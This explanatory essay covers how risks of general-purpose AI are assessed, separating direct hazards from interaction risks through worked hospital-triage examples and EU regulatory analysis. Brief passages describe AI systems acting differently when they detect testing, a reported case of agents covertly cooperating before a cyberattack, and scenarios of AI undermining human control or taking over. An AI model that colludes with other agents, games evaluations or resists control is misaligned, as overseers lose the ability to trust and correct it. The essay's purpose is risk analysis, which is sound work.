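# Direct hazards and interacting risks in general-purpose AI: why they need different analysis

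## How the risks of a general-purpose AI system are assessed

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. One model may summarise contracts for a law firm, write software for a bank and answer a student's questions about chemistry. Assessing the risks of such a system means working out what harm could come of it, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. For some risks, an analyst can follow one path from a property of the system to an injury or a loss. Other risks arise only from interactions among the system's capabilities, the places where people use it, other AI systems and the institutions that depend on them. Engineers have long-established tools for following single paths, but it is less settled how well those tools work when risks interact.

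In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) contrast general-purpose AI with narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. They also distinguish a model from a system. The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, and the system adds whatever people need to use it, such as a chat window or a content filter. A hospital that buys an AI system may therefore be using the same model as banks, schools and other hospitals.

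### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Risk analysts distinguish between hazard and risk, although everyday speech treats them as the same thing. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In an AI system, it may be a capability, a flaw or a form of access, such as permission to change patient records. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use the ocean as an example. It is a hazard whether or not anyone sails on it, but the risk is great for someone crossing in a rowboat and small for a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth. They write this relationship as risk = hazard / safeguards, which also shows that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. Awareness alone counts as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is safer than one who does not.

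Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, borrow a finer division of risk from the study of natural disasters. Besides the hazard, they consider exposure, meaning the people or things that could be harmed, and vulnerability, meaning how susceptible those people or things are. A volcano above an empty plain poses no risk to people because nobody is exposed. If a town is built there, the risk depends on the eruption, the number of residents, and whether they have shelters and an evacuation plan.

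In a hypothetical hospital, the emergency department uses a general-purpose model to rate how urgently each patient needs care. The hazard is that the model sometimes mistakes early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for influenza. The patients it rates are exposed to this hazard. Their vulnerability depends on how quickly a delay would hurt them and whether a nurse is likely to check them again. The harm is what a patient suffers from waiting too long.

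The division is useful because the three components can weigh very differently from one AI system to the next. Zanotti and colleagues compare a program that detects skin cancer, where a single mistake can be fatal, with the recommender systems that choose what people see online. A bad recommendation does little damage to any one person, but these systems reach almost everyone who uses the large platforms, so exposure dominates. With social robots for children or frail older people the main concern is the vulnerability of the users. The remedies differ too. A hospital could reduce the hazard by barring the model from certain diagnoses, reduce exposure by trying it on fewer patients, or reduce vulnerability by having a nurse check the waiting room every half hour. (In computer security, "vulnerability" has a narrower meaning, a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and Bengio and colleagues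 use the word in that sense.)

### What can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be

The most widely used account of risk itself also comes from Kaplan and Garrick. A risk analysis, they argue, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it did. Each answer to the first question is a scenario. An analyst who lists the scenarios and attaches a likelihood and a measure of damage to each one ends up with a set of triplets,

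R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its damage. On this account the whole list is the risk. Leave out the probabilities, and the pairs of scenario and damage that remain describe only the hazard.

Kaplan and Garrick object to expressing risk as probability multiplied by damage, the single figure many people prefer, because it makes a rare catastrophe look the same as a frequent nuisance. Some made-up figures for one year at the hospital illustrate the problem. The scenarios are mutually exclusive, as the method requires.

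| Scenario | Probability | Patients harmed | Product | Probability of at least this much harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single error reaches a patient | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.111 |
| The error recurs through a busy weekend | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| The error goes unnoticed all winter | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Multiplying probability by damage gives all three scenarios the same weight and a combined expected harm of 0.3 patients a year, but no hospital manager would regard them as equal. The last column shows the difference by adding up the probabilities, starting with the worst scenario. Plotting these totals against the damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. Where the probabilities are themselves uncertain, they draw a family of curves, so that an analyst can state, for example, with 90% confidence that harm of a given size occurs no more often than a given rate.

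Critics of early nuclear risk studies rightly objected that any such list is finite and may omit the dangerous scenario because nobody thought of it. Kaplan and Garrick accept this objection and add a category for all other scenarios. Its probability has to be based on evidence, like any other, and the main evidence is that nothing in the category has happened yet. This evidence gets stronger the longer people have been watching, so it is substantial after decades of operation but very weak after a few months with a new AI model.

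They also argue that a risk depends on what the person assessing it knows. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who found that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. Beforehand, he would have said that reaching into it was perfectly safe. Hospitals that buy an AI system can similarly lack information about its risks. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know which safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, but leave much of this undisclosed.

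### Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

Most published figures on AI risk measure what models can do. Developers run a model through a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, or ask a "red team" to search for inputs that cause unwanted behavior. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) distinguish this measurement of capabilities from scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building identifies the event that starts the path from hazard to harm, the conditions that path requires, the human actions and system states along the way, and the safeguards that may hold or fail. Risk estimation then assigns a likelihood and a severity to that path. In their view, capability scores are inputs to a risk model, but developers too often present them as its output.

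Suppose a hospital's triage model gives the right urgency for 97% of a thousand written test cases. To estimate how many patients the model would harm per year, the hospital also needs to know how many patients arrive with sepsis, how often the model misjudges their urgency, how often a nurse overrules a wrong rating, and what an extra two hours of waiting does to a person with sepsis. Two hospitals could install the same model and run very different risks because only one has enough nurses to catch its mistakes.

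The same holds for deliberate misuse. Touzet and colleagues cite a formula that multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse leads to harm. If tests have established the capability beyond doubt, the first probability is 1. If the chance of misuse is then 1 in 100 and the chance of harm after misuse is 1 in 10, the scenario has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If misuse becomes ten times as likely, perhaps because the model is now free to download, the scenario's probability rises to 1 in 100, but the capability score does not change.

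A higher capability score can mean either more or less risk. Better diagnosis makes the triage model safer, while better persuasive writing makes a model more useful to a fraudster. Assessors can tell whether a capability reduces or increases risk only by tracing the path to harm, which is a strong reason to do so before interpreting the score.

Some researchers have tried to turn benchmark results into probabilities. In a 2025 study by Murray, which Touzet and colleagues describe, cybersecurity experts looked at increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. They then estimated the probability that attackers with access to such a model would complete one particular step of an attack. These estimates depend on the experts' judgement and cover only that step.

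A hospital that put the 97% score into its calculation would have to allow for what Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap" between results in testing and behaviour in use. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Another study followed models with strong benchmark results through more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

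### Probabilistic risk assessment, and why AI is harder for it

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the systematic way to answer Kaplan and Garrick's questions for a complicated technology. It estimates risk from scenarios, each with a likelihood and a severity. According to NASA (2018), Boeing and Bell Labs developed fault trees, diagrams that work backward from a failure to its causes, around 1960 to evaluate launch systems for nuclear weapons. NASA tried early risk assessments on the Apollo programme, thought the resulting estimates too high, and dropped the approach until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The approach developed further in nuclear power. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the engineer Norman Rasmussen proposed in 1972 to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident for the US Atomic Energy Commission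 by combining fault trees, computers and operating data. His team had to estimate the probability of an accident that had never happened. According to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the 1975 report improved greatly on earlier fault-tree work, but its summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified. The criticism was so severe that the NRC disavowed the summary. By the NRC's account, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island restored the study's reputation, because equipment failures and human errors combined there in the way that its methods could model.

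This history shows that a shortage of past disasters does not by itself rule out PRA. Rasmussen's team had no record of the accident, but it had records of the parts and drawings of how they fitted together. General-purpose AI largely lacks both. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison with an electricity grid. An engineer can draw the grid's generators, transformers and breakers, note which ones back each other up, and combine their failure rates. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's models, has no such parts list. Its behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numerical settings that training has adjusted together, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. Its failure rate can also change when a developer releases a new version or trains the model further.

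The range of uses also matters. A reactor does one job in one place, but people use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never planned for, so its list of scenarios stays open, unlike a reactor's. Zanotti and colleagues consider starting with a small group of users and watching closely. They think this is worthwhile but limited, because some risks may appear only once a whole society uses the technology.

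Wisakanto and colleagues ask for less precision in their version of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Assessors place each scenario in broad bands of likelihood and severity, often a factor of ten wide, and must write down their reasoning. The project's website, PRA for AI, acknowledges that different assessors may reach inconsistent estimates and that the method may still miss unforeseen risks. An argument Kaplan and Garrick made in 1981 supports using such rough estimates, though some will doubt their value. They argued that probability expresses a state of knowledge, so a lack of data is exactly the situation that calls for it. This is persuasive as long as assessors report the uncertainty along with the estimate, which the summary of the 1975 reactor study did not do properly.

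### Ten hospitals

Suppose the invented hospital is one of ten in the same region. All ten use the same general-purpose model to rate how urgently patients need care. The regional ambulance service also sees the ratings and uses them to judge which emergency departments can take another serious case.

At one of the hospitals, the model rates a woman with early sepsis as a mild case of influenza, and she waits for hours. A wrong urgency rating like this at a single hospital is the direct hazard. An analyst can study how it leads to harm in that one system while treating everything outside the hospital as fixed.

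The interaction risk arises in another week, when the model makes the same error at all ten hospitals. Each department has more seriously ill patients than its ratings show, so the ambulance service, which relies on those ratings, sends new emergencies to full departments and past others that could have coped.

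## What separates a direct hazard from an interaction risk

The wrong rating at one hospital and the week of misdirected ambulances begin with the same flaw in the same model. To tell which kind of analysis each needs, an assessor can apply a separability test, which means checking whether they can estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm for one system and one path at a time, with everything else held fixed. If they can, the harm comes from a direct hazard. If the estimate is wrong unless they study several systems or paths together, the harm comes from an interaction risk.

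An analysis can include a condition and still hold it fixed. In the case of the woman with sepsis, the analyst needs to know how many nurses were on duty and how long patients usually wait, but can measure these once and treat them as constants. The other nine hospitals do not affect what happens to her. In the week of the shared error, what happens to a patient also depends on the other hospitals, because the ratings from all ten determine how full each department gets.

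### Measuring an interaction

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when two exposures, such as smoking and asbestos, both raise the risk of the same disease. They compare people who have neither exposure, only one of them, or both. The same comparison works for two features of AI systems. Let R00 be the risk when neither feature is present, R10 and R01 the risks when only one of them is, and R11 the risk when both are. The interaction contrast is

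R11 − R10 − R01 + R00.

A contrast of zero means the combination raises risk by the sum of the two separate effects. A positive contrast means it raises risk by more than that sum, and a negative contrast means it raises risk by less or even lowers it.

Suppose one of the ten hospitals makes two changes. It installs a new version of the triage model that can write instructions for other programs, which is a new capability. Its pharmacy also gives a separate AI ordering program permission to change patients' prescriptions. The table gives made-up figures for the probability that a wrong prescription harms a patient within a year.

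| Triage model can instruct other programs | Pharmacy program can change prescriptions | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.001 |
| Yes | No | 0.002 |
| No | Yes | 0.003 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.020 |

The capability alone adds 0.001 to the risk, and the access alone adds 0.002. Assessing the two programs separately and adding the results would give a risk of 0.004. The actual risk is 0.020, and the contrast is 0.020 − 0.002 − 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.016. Four fifths of the risk exists only because both features are present, and each program might have passed its own review.

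The contrast also shows why holding the rest of the world fixed can be a mistake. The new triage model adds 0.001 to the yearly risk if the pharmacy program cannot change prescriptions, and 0.017 if it can. The difference, 0.016, is the contrast. When the contrast is zero, the analyst's assumptions about the other system do not matter, but when it is large, the triage model has no single effect on risk to report.

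Whether two features interact can depend on the scale. Suppose the risk with both features were 0.005 instead of 0.020. That is still 0.001 more than the 0.004 that addition predicts, so the contrast is positive. But the capability alone doubles the original risk and the access alone triples it, so an analyst who expected the effects to multiply would predict six times the original risk, or 0.006. The combination is slightly less dangerous than that, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale but negative on the multiplicative scale.

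Addition is the better scale for estimating how many people will be hurt. If 10,000 hospitals had both features, 50 of them would harm a patient in a year, ten more than addition predicts, and a health ministry would want to know about that difference. Multiplication suits a harm that needs several steps in a row. For example, a wrong instruction may have to reach the pharmacy program, which then has to carry it out. If each feature affects only one of these steps, the analyst can study the steps separately and multiply. The joint risk would then be 0.006, exactly as the separate studies predict, even though the contrast is 0.002. A positive contrast is therefore a warning, not proof that a single-path analysis will fail. A joint risk of 0.020 is much stronger evidence, because neither adding nor multiplying the separate results comes close to it. Anyone who reports an interaction should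 state which scale they used.

### Features that are easily confused with interaction

Some risks look as if they involve interaction because the harm is indirect, delayed or very large. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers a way to keep such features apart by describing each risk along seven dimensions:

- Intent: whether someone means to cause the harm.
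- Competency: whether the AI causes harm by succeeding at something or by failing at it.
- Entity: whether the risk comes from humans, from AI or from both.
- Polarity: whether one agent is responsible or the harm arises among several and cannot be traced to any one of them.
- Linearity: whether causes lead to effects along a chain or through feedback loops and cascades.
- Reach: whether the harm stays with those involved in the activity or falls on third parties.
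- Order: whether the harm follows from the AI itself or from some earlier effect of it.

Linearity comes closest to the separability test. Chin bases it on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine into a disaster even when every component seems to be working as intended. Chin recommends traditional risk management for linear risks and suggests methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is used to find unsafe commands and missing feedback in a control structure, for non-linear ones. Polarity is also relevant because several agents can affect one another, though ten AI agents whose errors are unrelated are still just ten direct hazards.

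Indirect harm can still follow a single path. A wrong urgency rating may delay a blood test, which delays an antibiotic, which allows an infection to spread. This path takes longer to analyse than one with two steps, but the method is the same. Chin says cyberattacks cause harm less directly than biological weapons, because the damage depends on the target, but classes both as linear.

Second-order harm is a consequence of an earlier consequence, such as political instability after AI has caused mass unemployment. Chin distinguishes this from non-linearity, because a feedback loop can also produce first-order harm. Second-order harm can also occur without a feedback loop. If a patient who waited too long can no longer work, her family's loss of income is second-order, but estimating it doesn't require studying a second AI system.

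Whether a harm is slow or falls on outsiders does not show whether its path is separable. The environmental damage from data centres builds up over years, without any single triggering event, and reaches people who had nothing to do with AI. Chin still classes it as linear, because demand for AI leads to more data centres, these use more carbon-intensive energy, and the emissions do harm. The classification fits the path up to the emissions better than it fits what follows, since the climate has its own feedback loops.

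The size of the harm does not separate a direct hazard from an interaction risk either. A biological attack might kill a great many people by a single path from one attacker, while the two programs in the hospital pharmacy might interact and injure one patient.

Chin applies the dimensions to six potentially catastrophic risks. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "gradual loss of control" means people slowly lose influence as society comes to depend on many AI systems.

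| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single-agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single-agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single-agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
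| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multi-agent | Non-linear | Internalised | First |
| Environmental risk | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | Externalised | First |
| Geopolitical risk | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | Externalised | Second |

These entries come from the paper's summary table, which disagrees with its main text about gradual loss of control. The table lists competency as "competent" and order as "first-order", but the text lists both as "variable". The difference affects the choice of remedy, because Chin recommends capability tests for harm from competence and more trustworthy AI for harm from failure. It does not affect the entries for polarity and linearity.

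Some of the other entries are debatable. The table treats the harm from CBRN weapons as internalised, meaning largely confined to those involved in the activity, but most victims of a released pathogen would have had no part in the attack. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and assigns no probabilities. The table helps distinguish different features of a risk, but an analyst still has to examine the path to harm to find out whether a particular risk is separable.

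### Root causes and contributing factors

AI researchers were drawing a similar distinction before Chin's paper. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika argued against requiring every AI safety project to show that it directly prevents a particular failure, because the field would then neglect work that makes failures less likely indirectly. They traced this requirement to older methods of hazard analysis, which assume that a "root cause" sets off a sequence of events ending in an accident. Such methods capture only linear causes, whereas modern systems also contain feedback loops, circular causes and self-reinforcing processes. For complex systems, they recommended asking how various factors contributed to a failure instead of which one was ultimately responsible.

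Many of the contributing factors Hendrycks and Mazeika list are familiar from other industries. Staff may ignore warnings because they get too many, managers under competitive pressure may cut corners, and a company may reduce inspections or understaff its safety team. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such factors diffuse because they affect many possible failures without directly causing any.

A diffuse factor does not always create an interaction risk. If a hospital is short of nurses all year, the analyst can lower the probability that a nurse catches a wrong rating and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. But if the nurses check fewer patients because the model has been right for months, the model's past performance weakens the safeguard against its future errors. An estimate that keeps the nurses' behaviour constant will then become less accurate the longer the hospital uses the model.

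### Three hard cases

A model's advice on making a biological weapon is a direct hazard by the separability test, as it is in Chin's table, even though its interaction contrast is positive. The contrast is positive because the advice poses almost no risk unless somebody also has the intention, the equipment and the materials. But these are successive requirements on one path. In Chin's version, a malicious person uses an AI tool to help design a pathogen, produces it and releases it. An analyst can estimate how much one model helps at each step, given today's laboratories and controls, and then multiply the estimates.

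That answer is less secure when an attacker can combine several AI tools. Some tools trained on biological data can design proteins or even whole viruses. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI agents can now operate such tools through ordinary language, so people with less training can use them. Safety evaluations generally cover one tool at a time, so it is unclear whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk of a complete attempt. A survey that Bengio and colleagues cite found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. A chatbot developer who holds the rest of the world fixed is assuming that the other tools available to an attacker will stay the same, even though other developers keep releasing new ones.

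Sudden loss of control is harder to classify. Chin defines it as a takeover by one AI that quickly becomes far more capable than people, and classes it as linear and single-agent because one competent system makes the plan and carries it out. If the takeover happens that way, it is a direct hazard. But the classification depends heavily on how the scenario is described. Chin notes that arguments for this scenario seldom describe the physical steps, and takes the example path from a work of fiction in which an AI creates biological weapons and builds drones.

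Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control covers "one or more" AI systems. They say it requires three conditions: the AI must have the capability to undermine human control, it must have a tendency to use that capability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. A developer can try to test the capability and the tendency in a single model, but the opportunity depends on who installs the model, what they connect it to and who monitors it.

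The assumption of a single agent is already doubtful. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Loss of control is best treated as a direct hazard only where one system faces safeguards that it cannot influence. Where several systems can cooperate, or one AI monitors another and the two can affect each other, each system could pass its own tests and the combination could still be dangerous.

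A war that follows an AI race is a clearer case. In Chin's account, rivalry over AI raises tension between countries until almost any event could start a conflict. The hazard is the unstable relationship between the countries, and no AI model has to fail. To assess one country's AI programme, an analyst has to make an assumption about how its rival will respond. If the rival does nothing, the programme may add little to the risk of war, but if the rival speeds up its own programme, the first country may respond in turn. The analyst cannot treat these responses as fixed, because without them there would be no race.

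The table classes the war as second-order, but a second-order harm isn't always an interaction risk. If a single AI early-warning system mistook a flock of birds for missiles and a government fired in response, the war might be just as destructive, and it would also follow from an earlier effect. But an analyst could trace most of the path to the first shot by studying that one system and the officers who relied on it.

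### "Systemic risk" in EU law

In risk research, a systemic risk is a threat to a whole system, such as one bank's collapse bringing down others. That meaning is close to interaction risk. The EU's AI Act instead uses the term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. A company could therefore assess its "systemic risks" as the law expects without studying how its model interacts with anything.

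The details are in a code of practice for developers, published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

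The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, all taken from the Act. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on and use the model. None of these requires an interaction, so one bad model that millions of people use separately could meet all three.

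Signatories always have to assess four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

"Compounding or cascading" effects appear further down, among six contributing characteristics that developers consider when identifying systemic risks. The others include how fast the harm happens, how hard it is to reverse, and whether a few people or events can cause a disproportionate amount of it. A risk can legally count as systemic without any cascade. This is easy to miss in an example safety framework by METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models. The framework describes the four specified risks as having the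 potential for cascading effects, asymmetric impact "and/or" difficulty of containment. A biological attack could fit that description simply because a small group can kill many people.

The rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable also favour analysing direct hazards. For each of the four specified risks, a developer has to define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. The developer may add other information, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk, but may not drop the capability tiers. The developer can choose different criteria only for other systemic risks, and only if tiers are unsuitable. In the pharmacy example, the same capability could add 0.001 or 0.017 to the risk, depending on what another program was allowed to do.

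The Code does cover interactions elsewhere. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes collusion, conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems, and interactions with other AI models and systems in general. Developers are supposed to consider these sources when they look for risks beyond the four. They should also consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, the software into which others may build their model. The suggested safeguards include communication protocols and incident monitoring for groups of AI agents. A developer may write one report for several models if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others.

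These provisions allow a proper study of interactions, but they put the model's developer in charge of it. In the case of the ten hospitals, the developer might reasonably foresee that a hospital would connect the model to its patient records, but it is much less likely to know that a regional ambulance service relies on the ratings. The hospitals and the ambulance service do know, but this part of the Code applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

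An exemption from outside testing raises a similar problem. Developers do not need independent evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must foresee no materially different scenario for harm and know of no relevant difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards. If ten hospitals that had used ten different models all switched to the same one, they could all fail in the same way, but the model's benchmark scores would not change. The risk of a shared failure would count against the exemption only if the developer had foreseen it as a materially different scenario.

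### Where international reports place these risks

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" in another sense and warn that the EU defines it differently. They divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks are those that result from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, and the two they examine are effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

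Interaction risks can fall into any of the three classes in this classification. Malfunctions include both ordinary factual errors and the failures of several AI systems that work together. For example, two agents may fail to share a resource or may pass an error back and forth, and agents built on the same model may fail in the same way. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of such failures in systems already in use, based on research published before December 2025. The error at the ten hospitals would also be a malfunction, although it does its worst damage through the ambulance service. Malicious use includes the biological tools that are tested one at a time. The classes sort risks by how harm begins or how widely people use AI, and they are presented as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

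*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, sorts risks by their effects instead. Its five areas are crime and misuse, the integrity of information, critical systems, social and structural change, and catastrophic or existential harm. It has no separate area for interactions, which it describes as a general development in which risks arise across tool use, organisations and social networks and can amplify one another there. Sorting by effect seems better, since a fraud, a false news story or a power cut could each come from one system or from several acting on each other. An assessor would therefore have to apply the separability test within every area.

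### Is the distinction in the world or in the analysis?

One objection to separating direct hazards from interaction risks is that every hazard needs something else before it can do harm. A volcano above an empty plain, for example, harms no one. Hendrycks and Mazeika write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability and explain that the multiplication sign merely indicates interaction. By their equation, every risk involves some interaction. If so, the distinction would only reflect which factors an analyst had chosen to leave out.

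Every hazard does need a context, but only some contexts stay the same while the analyst studies the system. The number of patients who arrive with sepsis does not depend on how the model rates them, so a hospital can count them, use the count in its calculation and rely on the result until the count changes. The number of ambulances that arrive does depend on the ratings, including those from other hospitals, so no single number would be right for both an ordinary week and the week of the shared error.

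The analyst also decides where one system ends and the next begins, and could treat the ten hospitals and the ambulance service as a single system and look for paths to harm inside it. Once that boundary is set, however, whether the parts interact is a matter of fact. Two analysts who compare the same pharmacy with and without the same two features are estimating the same contrast, and with enough data their answers would converge. They may still disagree about whether to add or multiply, but only as a way to describe four risks that they both accept.

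A wider boundary does not remove the difficulty either. If each of ten hospitals can have either reliable or unreliable ratings in a given week, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations to consider, even before including what the ambulance service does. No hospital has the records to estimate them all, and no hospital manager has the authority to change how the others use the model. Although the boundary is a matter of choice, it therefore has practical consequences.

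Separability is also a matter of degree. Most systems affect each other a little, and a contrast of 0.00001 would rarely justify a joint study. A joint study becomes worthwhile when the interaction could change a decision, such as whether to let the pharmacy program alter prescriptions. Separability depends on the period too, since nurses' habits may be constant enough for a one-week estimate but not for a three-year one. An assessor who treats a risk as a direct hazard should therefore record what the estimate holds fixed and for how long, so the hospital knows which changes would require a new estimate.

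## Analysing a direct hazard as a chain of events

Once an assessor has decided that a harm comes from a direct hazard, they can analyse it using a routine from older branches of engineering. The assessor picks one hazard and lists the steps that lead from it to a harm. They then estimate the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier steps have happened. Finally, they multiply these probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole path and state how severe the harm would be.

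Analysts can write down the steps in the chain as a fault tree, which works backward from the harm, or as an event tree, which works forward from a first event to its possible outcomes.

### Working forward and backward

At one of the ten hospitals, the chain might begin when the model rates a patient with early sepsis as a mild case of influenza. A nurse may notice that the patient is too ill to wait. If not, a blood test may reveal the infection in time. If both safeguards fail, the patient waits for hours, and the delay may do lasting harm. Suppose the probability that the nurse misses the mistake is 0.2, the probability that the test then comes too late is 0.25, and the probability that the long wait does lasting harm is 0.4. The event tree has four outcomes.

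| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse catches the mistake | 1 − 0.2 | 0.80 |
| The blood test catches it | 0.2 × 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Long wait, full recovery | 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Long wait, lasting harm | 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 | 0.02 |

If the model makes this mistake five times a year, the hospital can expect 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 harmed patients a year.

The 0.25 is the share of blood tests that come too late among patients whose condition a nurse has already missed. Many of these patients will have arrived on busy nights, when the laboratory is slow too, so an assessor who used the share for all blood tests would underestimate the risk of this path.

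A fault tree for the same hospital would start from "lasting harm from late treatment" and list what has to be true for it to happen. Engineers join the causes with AND gates, where every cause below the gate is necessary, and OR gates, where any one of them is enough. The nurse's mistake sits above an OR gate with two causes. Either nobody checks the patient, which has a probability of 0.1, or somebody checks but mistakes the signs for influenza, which happens in 11% of the remaining cases. The probability of the nurse's mistake is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11, or about 0.2. Working backward can also reveal paths that the event tree left out. For example, treatment could come late after a correct rating if a clerk attached the rating to the wrong patient's record.

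Deciding how finely to split the steps takes judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that narrow steps show where a path is most likely to break. But an expert who estimates one broad step draws on everything she knows about it, including causes nobody has written down. If a diagram lists six reasons why a nurse might miss sepsis, an estimate based only on those six omits any others. Murray, Barrett and colleagues therefore stop splitting once an expert can estimate a step. They also leave out any step that isn't necessary for the harm to occur, and avoid counting the same failure twice.

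### A worked case

Deliberate misuse needs different steps because it depends on someone's decision. Wisakanto and colleagues' formula for misuse, introduced earlier, gives three: a capability exists, someone misuses it, and harm results.

Suppose the hospital's model might be able to piece together a patient's full medical history for an employee who has no right to see it. Tests have been inconclusive, so the hospital puts the probability that the capability exists at 0.5. If it does exist, the hospital estimates a 0.02 probability that an employee will misuse it within a year. Access logs would probably expose the employee before any patient was harmed, so the probability of harm after misuse is 0.1. The probability of harm within a year is therefore 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. If such a leak would harm 50 patients, the expected number of patients harmed is 0.05 a year,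 though the hospital should also record the probability and the severity separately.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves the result, so in that sense no step matters more than another. But the probabilities differ in how far they could rise. Better tests could at most double the capability estimate, to 1, which would raise the result to 0.002, whereas misuse could in principle become fifty times as likely.

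The steps also differ in how much they reduce the probability of harm. SaferAI, the research organisation where Murray and colleagues work, measures this in its post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a step's probability. Logarithms turn the product of the probabilities into a sum, so each step can have a percentage share of the total. In the hospital's case, misuse accounts for 57%, so the main protection is that few employees would do such a thing.

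Uncertainty in the probability estimates also carries through the multiplication. The table assumes that each true probability could be higher or lower than its estimate by a given factor.

| Step | Estimate | Could be wrong by a factor of | Share of surprisal | Factor for the result if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability exists | 0.5 | 1.6 | 10% | 5.8 |
| Misused, given that it exists | 0.02 | 5 | 57% | 2.3 |
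| Harm, given misuse | 0.1 | 2 | 33% | 5.3 |

If all three estimates were wrong in the same direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of up to 1.6 × 5 × 2 = 16, giving a range from 0.00006 to 0.016. This is unlikely if the errors are unrelated, because they would partly cancel. A fair range is then a factor of about 6 either way, from 0.00016 to 0.006. The last column shows how much perfect knowledge of each step would narrow this range. Perfect knowledge of the model's capability, the least uncertain step, would barely narrow it, so a hospital would gain little by spending its whole budget on testing the model. Perfect knowledge of how often employees misuse such access would narrow the range to a factor of 2.3.

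The product of the best estimates, 0.001, is also lower than the average result, because high values lie much further above it than low values lie below it. If each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the average is about 0.0018, nearly twice the product.

### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

In December 2025, SaferAI applied this kind of analysis to cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier study from a single step, estimated by experts, to whole attacks. The researchers sorted attacks by attacker, target and type, and chose nine scenarios that were realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to get worse with AI.

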